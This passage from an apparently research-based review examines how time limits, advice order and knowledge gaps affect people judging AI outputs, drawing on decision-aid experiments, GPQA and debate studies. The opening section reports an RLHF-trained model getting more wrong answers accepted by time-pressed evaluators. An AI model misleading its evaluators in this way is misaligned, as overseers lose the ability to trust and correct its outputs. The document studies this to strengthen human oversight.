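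The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models of this kind. But the evaluators, who had three minutes and access to the passage, did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would make as many mistakes when judging a model trained on full stories.

### No group had a longer limit

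Every reader had three minutes and every programmer had ten. The same limits applied before and after RLHF, so they cannot be the sole cause of the increase in misses, but a longer limit might have made that increase much smaller. Wen and colleagues mention the fixed limits among the study's limitations, along with not comparing evaluators of different ability.

The study does not show how much of the 24-point increase with the task-specific reward depended on the short time limit. Suppose another group of readers had half an hour per answer. If they accepted 10% of the earlier model's wrong answers and 12% of the trained model's, nearly all of the increase would have depended on the short limit. If they accepted 20% and 44%, the extra time would have made them better at checking both models but left the increase unchanged.

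Extra time would probably remove more of the increase on the reading task than on the programming task. The reward model didn't have the story, so training never tested the reading model's arguments against it. A reader with enough time to finish the story could check them. But the programming model was rewarded for programs that passed simple tests, and a programmer with more time might just write more simple tests.

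A longer limit could also become less effective once developers train on the judgments it produces. If raters took 20 minutes per program, training would reward the errors they missed in that time. To test this, researchers would need to train one model on ten-minute judgments and another on 20-minute judgments, then randomly assign evaluators to check each model under both limits.

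## Experiments that randomly vary the time people have to use AI advice

Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator on a task the same time limit, so their results don't show how many misses a longer limit would have prevented. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning people to different limits, such as 10 or 25 seconds. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference in accuracy too large to be chance must come from the time limit.

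Most oversight experiments don't randomly vary how much time people have, but several experiments on decision aids do. A decision aid is an AI system that recommends an option, such as a diagnosis, which a person can accept or reject. Extra time may lead the person to reject more wrong advice, more right advice, or both.

### Ten or thirty minutes with a chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 online participants a longer task than most such experiments use. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for the city dropping its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and each wrote an essay defending a decision.

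Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot without a limit had taken 20 minutes on average. Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o questions about the documents the whole time, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repeated arguments and writing errors.

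| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Participants who started without the chatbot gained three or four points from the extra 20 minutes, while those who started with it gained about one. This difference in gains is the best-supported result. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start clearly did better than those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, people who started without it scored about a point higher, but no two groups differed significantly.

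A lack of time without the chatbot can't explain the small gains. Participants who had the chatbot for the first 10 of their 30 minutes then worked without it for 20 minutes, as long as the late group did before getting it. Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned. People who started alone made about two more such arguments with 30 minutes than with 10, while people who started with the chatbot made almost no more. Those who had it throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. People who started with the chatbot seem to have settled early for what it gave them.

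The chatbot was more useful to people who had already formed a view. Eight participants in the 30-minute group with late access had argued only against the company's offer. Once the chatbot became available, they added an average of 2.2 arguments in favor of the offer.

The experiment does not measure how often people accept wrong advice. In their own tests, the researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so participants probably had few errors to catch. It is also unclear whether participants were randomly assigned to 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers say they randomly assigned access to the chatbot but do not explicitly say the same about time, and the longer session paid $8 instead of $4, so it may have attracted different people. This could distort the overall benefit of extra time. It is less likely to explain why the benefit depended on access, because all four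 access groups within a session received the same pay.

### Ten to twenty-five seconds with a prediction

An earlier experiment directly measured whether people rejected wrong advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether students would pass a class. For each student, participants saw ten facts, such as the number of absences and past failures, and an AI prediction. They first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was right 85% of the time.

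They then judged 36 more students in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The order of the limits was random, and nobody could move on before the time ran out. Everyone saw the same students in the same order, so different participants judged the same student under different limits.

For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each additional second raised the rejection rate by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the true gain from 15 extra seconds could be anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points.

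For the other 28 students, participants rejected about 10% of the predictions under every time limit. Most of these predictions were correct, so the extra time did not noticeably increase rejection of correct advice.

Extra time also did little to help participants catch the AI's genuine errors. Of all 36 predictions, 58.3% were right, so seven of the 28 unaltered ones were wrong. Participants rejected 10% of these 28, or about three. Even if all three were wrong, participants accepted more than half of the AI's genuine errors, however long they had. These errors involved students whose results did not fit the usual pattern, and Rastogi and colleagues think participants knew no more about such cases than the AI did. Extra time helped with the reversed predictions because the facts on the screen pointed to the right answer.

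When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The accuracy of a person with AI advice is then

accuracy = a × A + (1 − a) × R,

where a is the share of the advice that is right, A is the share of right advice she accepts, and R is the share of wrong advice she rejects. Time is most valuable where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving people longer when the AI has low confidence in its prediction, and less time when its confidence is high.

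The experiment tested this policy on 479 people. The AI received only seven of the ten facts about each student, so participants had information it lacked. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI made a wrong prediction with low confidence.

| Group | Time for these predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 s | 61.8% |
| Same limit for every student | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
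| Limit chosen at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% |
| Longer limit when the AI was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% |
| Longer limit, and told that the AI was unsure | 25 s | 43.8% |

People without advice judged 61.8% of these students correctly in 25 seconds, while people given wrong advice judged 37.5% correctly in the same time. The second group had enough time and information to do better, so the advice must have misled them.

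An extra 7.5 seconds alone raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Based on the first experiment, the expected gain was about 7 points, though a gain this small is within its confidence interval. Participants did better when they also learned that the AI was unsure, but no group received this warning without the extra time, so the experiment cannot show whether the time contributed. Across all students, accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group, with or without advice.

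The policy also reduced agreement with the AI's confident predictions among participants who had not been told why the time limits changed. They agreed with 84% of these predictions, compared with 88% in the groups whose limits did not depend on the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues had expected participants to accept nearly all of them, because they had only 10 seconds for each. The researchers suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

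### Time pressure before and after the advice

In both of Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, the advice was on the screen from the start. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared this arrangement with one in which people answer first and see the advice afterwards. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose one of several medicines for a sick alien, using a list of its symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, an acceptable but inferior one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. It also gave a reason that participants could easily check.

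In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. They were randomly assigned to see or not see two timers, one for the whole session and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned red at zero, but participants could continue. They earned half credit for an inferior medicine.

| Condition | Accuracy, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Inferior or wrong advice followed |
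|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture of the three | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When people saw the advice before answering, time pressure increased how often they followed bad advice by 18 percentage points. When they had to answer first, the increase was 8 points, though this result is less certain. Without time pressure, the order did not make a significant difference, so asking people to answer first mattered mainly when they were in a hurry.

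When participants saw the advice first, time pressure lowered their accuracy by only 3 points, partly because only 40% of the advice was bad and half of that still earned partial credit. If the 18-point rise in acceptance of bad advice was spread evenly over inferior and wrong medicines, it could have lowered accuracy by at most 18 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 5 points. Participants may also have accepted more of the good advice under pressure, which would have offset some of the loss. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people followed good advice, so we can't tell whether the timers made participants worse at telling good advice from bad or more willing to accept both.

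An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. People in the advice-first condition followed 56% of the bad advice with timers and 51% without, a difference that was not significant. Participants also kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. In the blocks without timers, those in the advice-first condition averaged 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for those in the main experiment who had never seen a timer. This carryover could be a problem for a two-response design, where the same person answers first under a deadline and then again without one.

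The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on the person. In both experiments, participants who followed a lot of bad advice early on mostly continued to do so. In the main experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into heavy and light followers of bad advice. On hard puzzles with timers, heavy followers in the mixed condition scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Light followers did equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small. None of the personality traits the researchers measured significantly predicted who would be a heavy follower.

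*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separates the time people have before they see the AI's advice from the time they have after it. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of more time for the initial answer depended on the task.

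This looks like the opposite of Rastogi and colleagues' first result, in which more time made people follow wrong advice less. The difference is probably due to whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. People in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it first and their own if they had already given one. Cao and colleagues did find that participants generally stuck to their initial responses. In either case, more time makes it easier to abandon the first answer. Following the AI more often is an improvement only when the AI is right.

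### Making people think before they see the advice

An interface can require people to think instead of giving them more time. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. One asks for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Together, these features significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

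The benefit was larger for people with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The people most likely to accept advice without thinking may therefore benefit least. Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. This could be a problem outside the laboratory, where people can often choose another tool or turn the feature off.

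Swaroop and colleagues found no significant benefit from asking participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice when there were no timers. They suggest that unfamiliar logic puzzles make everyone think carefully anyway, so requiring an answer first helps less. People who only glance at a familiar kind of document have more room to improve.

Asking for an answer first can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, a study of X-ray diagnosis, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared showing the AI's findings alongside the image and showing them only after participants had made their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues cite the study for the concern that experts who have already put effort into a diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI. They also report that participants took about as long with either arrangement. If so, any difference in their decisions must have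 come from the order of the steps rather than from extra time.

Making people wait does not guarantee that they use the time. Rastogi and colleagues' participants had to wait until the limit expired, but only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of their time. Another 24 said they did so occasionally, and eight rarely or never. The 25-second condition may have helped because some people used the extra time to reconsider, while others just waited for the next student. Asking participants for an answer, a reason or a quotation at least leaves a record of whether they did something with the time.

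### Time spent and time allowed

Many researchers only record how long people take. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

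The time people spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). But when Beck and colleagues divided participants into four equal groups by time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower participants were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

Both results can be true because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. If accuracy rises during the first few minutes and then levels off, someone who leaves the page open during lunch will have a very long recorded time but no higher accuracy, and a few such people can flatten the line. The model just counts them in the slowest quarter. The adjustments could also matter. If people who like AI worked more slowly but also trusted it more, their misses would hide some of the benefit of taking longer. Finally, with so many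 participants, a model can detect an effect that explains very little of the variation in accuracy.

Changes in the two kinds of mistake also partly cancel out in overall accuracy. Suppose a slower group accepts 8 percentage points fewer of the wrong suggestions but rejects 6 points more of the right ones. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, its accuracy rises by only (4 × 8 − 3 × 6)/7 = 2 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that time hardly mattered, even though the slower group accepted substantially fewer suggestions of both kinds.

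Participants chose their own pace, so these results don't show that giving the faster ones more time would have had the same effect. Beck and colleagues say that spending a long time on a screen may reflect uncertainty or lead people to see errors where there are none. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, which randomized the order of the time limits, more time did not noticeably increase how often people rejected correct advice.

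Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much effort it took to reject an AI suggestion. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer suggestions than the others, both wrong and right. So people may avoid extra work even when the task has no stated time limit.

Some suggestions were hard to judge for reasons that had little to do with time. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which figures counted. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so these misses suggest inattention or shallow reasoning. For another table, the suggestion was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. They needed to know the difference between two ways of measuring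 emissions from purchased electricity, which Beck and colleagues think online workers are unlikely to know.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they too rejected more correct suggestions. If a study of time limits lets people choose their own condition, these differences in attitude could easily look like an effect of time.

### From recommendations to written answers

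These results apply only partly to judging written AI answers. Rastogi and colleagues' participants could take in ten facts in a few seconds, and Swaroop and colleagues' participants could solve a puzzle themselves in about a minute, so extra seconds let them finish their own reasoning. The 19-point gain from 15 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how much time a judge needs if she first has to find the evidence in a long document.

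A recommendation also gives people less to evaluate than a written answer does. An answer of several paragraphs can combine true statements, a false one and a persuasive argument, and reading it leaves less time to check it. The judge may also reject one sentence but accept the conclusion, which rates of accepting and rejecting simple recommendations don't capture.

The effect of extra time on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose extra time raises rejection of wrong advice by 19 points and rejection of right advice by 2 points. If 60% of the advice is right, the formula above gives a gain in accuracy of 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 2, or 6.4 points. If 95% is right, accuracy falls by about 1 point. Extra time might still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, but experiments with an AI that is often wrong will overstate how much extra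 time improves accuracy when the AI is usually right.

The effect of order probably does carry over to judging AI outputs. A judge who reads a fluent answer before forming her own view is in much the same position as the participants who saw the recommendation first, and a short limit will make it harder for her to move away from that answer. A longer limit may not be enough to undo this. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, whose task is the closest to judging long answers, participants who started with the chatbot made little use of 20 additional minutes.

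People may also rely on cues in a written answer instead of checking it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 participants written answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web to check them. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning did less outside checking, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. The study did not vary how much time participants had, but judges given more time could likewise use it to study the AI's account of its own reliability without opening any sources.

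## Expert-level questions that non-experts miss after half an hour of searching

In most of the experiments with AI advice, participants could have worked out the answer themselves. GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows what happens when people lack the knowledge to do that. It has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A question is Google-proof if skilled people from other fields can't answer it even with half an hour and unrestricted web access.

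### What the human scores show

Experts with PhDs in the relevant field and skilled non-experts from other fields answered the questions. The non-experts could use any website but no AI assistant, and they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, the experts were right 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

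Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the same two figures, 65% and 34%, for Diamond, the subset containing the 198 most challenging questions. But the UK government's *GPQA* page lists an expert score of 69.7% on Diamond, so the two figures probably describe the full set.

After correction for chance, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, GPQA's experts scored 0.53 and its non-experts, who had half an hour with the web, scored 0.12. The non-experts did worse than QuALITY readers given 45 seconds with a story, who scored 0.31.

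Non-experts spent 30 minutes on average, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of their misses, but it could explain some. If half of the attempts took 10 minutes and half took 60, the average would be 35 minutes, and many wrong answers would have followed only a short search.

The experts missed questions too. Their score rises to 74% when Steel.dev discounts the mistakes they recognised on looking back. They had the knowledge to avoid those mistakes, so inattention or shallow reasoning may explain up to nine points of their errors.

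### One question, three ways to answer it

The UK government page includes an example physics question. Given the lifetimes of two quantum states, the person answering must choose the energy difference that would let someone tell the states clearly apart. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV).

A physicist knows that a short-lived state's energy is spread over a range of about ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ is a constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The shorter of the two lifetimes is 10⁻⁹ seconds, so the spread is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV. Only the first option is larger than that.

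A non-expert who has never seen this formula might find it within minutes. The question mentions lifetimes, which suggests searching for how a state's lifetime affects its energy.

A judge could also find the answer without knowing any physics. If a difference of 10⁻⁸ eV were enough to tell the states apart, 10⁻⁴ eV would be too, and the question would have two correct answers. The largest option must therefore be right. A judge who has given up on the physics might notice this if she kept thinking, so a wrong answer could come from shallow reasoning as well as from a lack of knowledge.

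Most GPQA questions presumably don't allow such shortcuts, or the non-experts would have scored much higher than 34%. The shortcut also works only because the question lists the possible answers. Someone checking a written explanation of why the states are distinguishable would still need to understand the physics.

### Why thinking longer does not supply missing knowledge

A judge who thinks for longer without gathering new information still has only what she already knows and what is in front of her. If both would be the same whether answer A or answer B was correct, she will make the same choice in either case, however long she thinks.

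A knowledge gap lowers the asymptote λ of the speed-accuracy curve but need not change the rate β. A quick thinker who lacks the relevant concept may reach her low ceiling within a minute and gain nothing from another hour. Any of Bowman and colleagues' participants who had never heard of Lewin's leadership experiment were in this position when they answered the MMLU question about it. A judge who can rule out two of four options but can't choose between the other two will level off at 50% accuracy.

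More time can help a judge fill some apparent gaps in her knowledge, because she can deduce the missing facts from what she already knows. Someone who has forgotten the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 can add them up. A good physicist who has forgotten how lifetime affects energy may be able to derive it. But a judge can't deduce a compound's boiling point from general principles with any precision, so she has to know it, measure it or look it up.

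GPQA's scores alone don't show how many misses came from too little time and how many from missing knowledge. Non-experts scored 34% after half an hour, but with only one condition, we can't tell whether their accuracy had levelled off or might have reached, say, 60% after three hours. The experts' higher scores suggest missing knowledge, since the non-experts were also skilled. Testing this directly would require giving some non-experts much longer than others.

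### What time in a library can buy

A judge with a library or the web can use her time to learn, which raises the accuracy she could reach with unlimited time. Whether half an hour is enough depends on what she needs to learn.

She may need only a fact that takes a few minutes to find, such as the statutory minimum term in the lease example.

Some experiments allow far more time for this kind of search. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), nine evaluators used the internet and journals to answer questions about findings in the scientific literature, with up to a week for each 20-question quiz. Evaluators who scored at least 80% earned a bonus that doubled their pay for each correct answer, while those below 60% got only an extra dollar per correct answer. The deadline can have caused few of their misses, since they had so much time and a good reason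 to use it.

*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for AI systems that search the web, set a shorter limit. Six people with master's degrees or doctorates had up to two hours per question. An evaluator who gave a wrong answer kept working until she found the right one or time ran out. This procedure measures whether people can find an answer, but not whether they can tell that they have found it. Normally, nobody tells a person judging AI outputs to keep working after a wrong verdict.

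A judge may instead need a skill that takes longer than half an hour to learn. For example, chemists work out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a chart of how the molecule responds to radio waves in a magnetic field. A non-expert can find an NMR textbook in seconds and read the relevant chapter in an hour, but she may need weeks of practice before she can tell whether an AI system has read an unfamiliar spectrum correctly.

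A non-expert judge is worse off if she doesn't know what to look for. Suppose an AI system predicts the main product of a reaction in which a base removes hydrogen and bromine from a molecule, leaving a double bond. The judge finds Zaitsev's rule, which says that the double bond usually forms where it has more carbon groups attached. The system's answer follows the rule, so she approves it. But the base in the question is bulky, and bulky bases often produce the opposite result. Any organic chemistry textbook explains this, but she has no reason to look for it. Another hour of searching might only bring up more pages that confirm the rule.

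This judge might stop after five minutes of her half hour, which could look like carelessness in a log of her time. An experimenter could check by asking her whether the size of the base matters. If she then finds the exception and corrects her answer, she lacked only a clue about where to look. If she reads about the exception but can't apply it, she also lacks a method.

Accuracy could level off and later rise again because some questions take much longer to learn to answer than others. In a made-up example, a judge faces 100 questions with four options each. She knows the answers to 10. For another 20, she needs a fact that she can find within half an hour, and for 40 she needs a method that takes months to learn. For the remaining 30, she wouldn't know what to look for. She guesses when she lacks the fact or method she needs.

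| Time and resources | Questions she can answer | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount of time, no sources | 10 | 32.5% |
| Half an hour per question, with the web | 30 | 47.5% |
| One hour per question, with the web | 30 | 47.5% |
| Months of study, then half an hour per question | 70 | 77.5% |

This judge would do no better with an hour on the web than with half an hour, but would improve with months of study. A researcher who compared only the two shorter times might wrongly conclude that more time can't help. The last figure is probably too low, because someone who studies a field for months also learns what to look for.

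People also differ in how much they can learn in a given time, as Recchia and colleagues' web researchers did, so half an hour may be enough for one non-expert and far too short for another.

Whether time can close a knowledge gap therefore depends on how much time and what resources the judge has. GPQA is evidence that roughly half an hour with the web is not enough, but it provides little evidence about a judge who can study for a month or telephone a chemist. Anyone who reports a human score should state how long the people had and what resources they could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models perform on tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires this when developers compare a model with people. According to the standard, people who lack time, tools or motivation may score artificially low, which could make the model look more dangerous than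 it is.

*SciPredict* (2026), in which people and AI models predict the results of scientific experiments, has a design that could directly test for a knowledge gap. Experts answered each question, explained their reasoning and rated their confidence, then answered the same questions again with selected background knowledge.

People who answer again after receiving the background could improve because they thought about the question a second time. A control group that answered twice without the background would show whether this was the cause. Extra thinking would explain the gain if the control group improved just as much, while receiving the missing knowledge would explain it if only the group with the background improved.

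### Deliberating from a wrong belief

A judge can also start from a false belief, which is worse than knowing nothing. If she is certain that supersonic passenger planes never flew, she may reason well from that belief and reach a wrong conclusion about aviation policy in the 1970s. The speed-accuracy curve can represent this with a negative asymptote. With λ = −1 and the same δ and β as in the first example, a judge choosing between two answers would be right 39% of the time after 45 seconds, but only 24% after five minutes. She would do worse with more time because she would work out more of what follows from the false belief.

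In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start from such beliefs. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Participants could not consult outside sources.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers call this choice the participant's general prior belief (GPB). They call participants who chose the true statement "grounded" judges and those who chose the false one "erroneous" judges. The labels describe what participants already believed, not information the researchers gave them.

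Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had supported exploratory research and then given up on the idea. The false statement always fitted the false general belief, so people who held that belief had a reason to choose it.

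Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the question, each arguing for one of the two specific statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The participants then answered again. Some also discussed the question in a chat room and answered a third time. In the human-only groups, two to four participants talked for 3 to 10 minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. In the mixed groups, one participant exchanged short messages with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements. Participants did not know whether they were talking to people or machines.

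| Setting | General belief | People | Right before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | – |
| Debate only | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | – |
| Human-only group | True | 77 | 66.2% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Human-only group | False | 50 | 30.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Mixed group | True | 57 | 64.91% | 66.67% | 70.18% |
| Mixed group | False | 48 | 33.33% | 39.58% | 41.67% |

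The people with false beliefs were right less than half the time before the debate, which is worse than guessing. In the human-only groups, reading the debate raised their accuracy by 18 percentage points, but discussing it afterwards didn't raise it further, because two of the 50 switched to the right answer and two switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 63 to 68.

The debate could help by giving participants facts they lacked. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. A participant who thought no supersonic airliner had existed could not have worked this out by reasoning. The other people in the chat had read the same debate and could not look anything up, so they often had little to add.

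In the mixed groups, accuracy rose at both stages, but the increases amount to very few people. From start to end, the number who were right rose from 37 to 40 of the 57 people with true beliefs, and from 16 to 20 of the 48 with false beliefs. None of these changes was statistically significant. The models were also arguing for the two statements, so any small gain during deliberation could have come from new information rather than more time to think.

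The effect of the debate itself is better established. Across both kinds of judge in Carro and colleagues' debate-only condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. The gains measured separately for people with false beliefs were larger, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. These people also had more room to improve.

A single adviser did not produce the same benefit. In the consultancy condition, accuracy among people with false beliefs went from 37.5% to 34.4%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 74. Asking people a second time is therefore probably not enough to correct such beliefs. The comparison with debate is only rough, because the adviser argued for the false statement about half of the time.

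The study did not isolate the effect of time. No group spent another ten minutes thinking about the question alone, and people in a chat room may follow the majority as well as reason together. The human-only groups included only 50 people with false beliefs, so the study could have missed a benefit of a few points. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

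The results still suggest that extra deliberation does little to help people who start from a false belief, unless it introduces facts that contradict the belief. A more direct test would randomly assign such people to spend ten minutes thinking alone, talking with others who share the belief, or reading a short factual account.

### Models that outscore the experts

Steel.dev reports that GPT-4 answered 39% of GPQA's questions correctly when the benchmark appeared. The model did slightly better than the non-experts and much worse than the experts, as sandwiching requires.

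GPQA no longer separates leading models from experts in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the new model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and five others scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. The top score in Vals AI's independent ranking, *GPQA Diamond*, is about 95%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have become too high to tell the models apart.

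A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond gets about eight of the 198 questions wrong, which leaves a judge few errors to catch. If she overrules 5% of the model's correct answers, she loses nine or ten, more than she could gain by correcting every mistake.

The non-experts' 34% is still useful evidence about people, because a better model doesn't change what non-experts could find in half an hour. But to study how non-experts supervise a model on these questions, researchers would now need either an older model that makes more mistakes or a set of answers with deliberate errors. To use newer models, they would need harder questions and people who know enough to write a reliable answer key.

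## Separating inattention from shallow reasoning

Extra time usually helps little when a judge lacks the knowledge she needs. It may help a lot when she was inattentive or reasoned too little, so when extra time corrects a miss, we still don't know whether inattention or shallow reasoning caused it. Given ten more minutes with the lease, one judge may read the definition she skipped on page 8, and another may finally compare the definition with the start date. Both then reject the wrong answer, so their results look the same.

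The two judges need different help, though. Highlighting the definition would help the first judge and take almost no effort. The second judge has already read it and may need a question, such as "Have 24 months passed since the lease began?"

An experimenter could ask each judge afterwards what page 8 says, but people forget what they have read, and judges learn from the question that page 8 matters. Researchers have also used less direct methods, such as having the same judge answer twice, showing her where the flaw is, or recording where she looked and how long she took.

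### Answering the same question twice

In a two-response design, a person answers a problem quickly, then sees it again and takes as long as she likes to give a final answer. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) used this design to study reasoning. They asked for the first answer that came to mind and found that people spent little time rethinking it and rarely changed it. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) note as a weakness that nothing except the instruction stopped participants from thinking before their first answer.

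Bago and De Neys therefore made it harder for participants to think. In one type of problem, a person picked at random from a group of 995 accountants and 5 clowns is funny. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the numbers make an accountant much more likely. In another type, participants judged whether a conclusion follows logically. For example, the conclusion of "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is true but does not follow from the premises.

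The researchers ran four experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, participants were only asked to answer quickly. In the second, they had a three-second deadline, and in the third, they had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots. Remembering the dots occupied working memory, which people need for deliberate reasoning. To choose the deadline, the researchers had 52 other people read the problems and click on any answer without trying to solve them. This took just under three seconds on average, so the deadline left participants little time to do more than read the problem.

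The results were similar in all four experiments. The table gives the averages for problems in which the stereotype or prior belief suggested the wrong answer.

| First answer → final answer | Group problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong → wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong → right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right → wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the second attempt, people corrected only about 15% of their wrong first answers on the group problems and 11% on the logic problems. Some people also changed a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy rose by just 7 and 2 points, respectively.

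A wrong answer that a participant keeps even with unlimited time is therefore weak evidence that they lacked the knowledge to correct it. Some participants may not have known how to use the numbers. But those who kept a wrong answer were very confident in it and spent less time on the second attempt than those who changed their minds, so many probably saw no reason to think again.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) used the same design for a task closer to checking AI outputs. In the main experiment, 1,012 online participants each judged whether 16 headlines from social media were accurate. Half of the headlines were true and half false, and each half was split evenly between headlines that suited Republicans and ones that suited Democrats. Most participants answered twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, the average time that 104 other people had needed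 to read a headline, and they had to remember a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. For the second, they had no deadline and no dots to remember. The rest, a baseline group, answered only once, without any limit.

Participants believed false headlines less often in their final answers than in their first ones, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. The coefficients imply that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third, which would take someone who at first believed 30% of the false headlines down to 23%. The gap between true and false headlines widened by 0.36 on the log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52). In a preliminary study with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, it widened by 0.47.

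The final answers were no more partisan than the first ones, although some psychologists had predicted that people would use the extra thought to defend headlines that favoured their own party.

A person who corrects her answer on the second try knew enough to judge the headline correctly, unless she looked it up, as an online participant with unlimited time could. The correction does not show why her first answer was wrong. The seven-second deadline matched the average reading time, so slower readers may not have finished the headline. Others may have reasoned shallowly: they read the headline, found it plausible, and only later remembered that the senator it quoted had left office. The dots also drew attention away from the headline, and they disappeared when the deadline did, so undivided attention may have contributed as much to the correction as extra time. Testing the deadline and the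 dots in separate groups, as Bago and De Neys did, would help to separate their effects.

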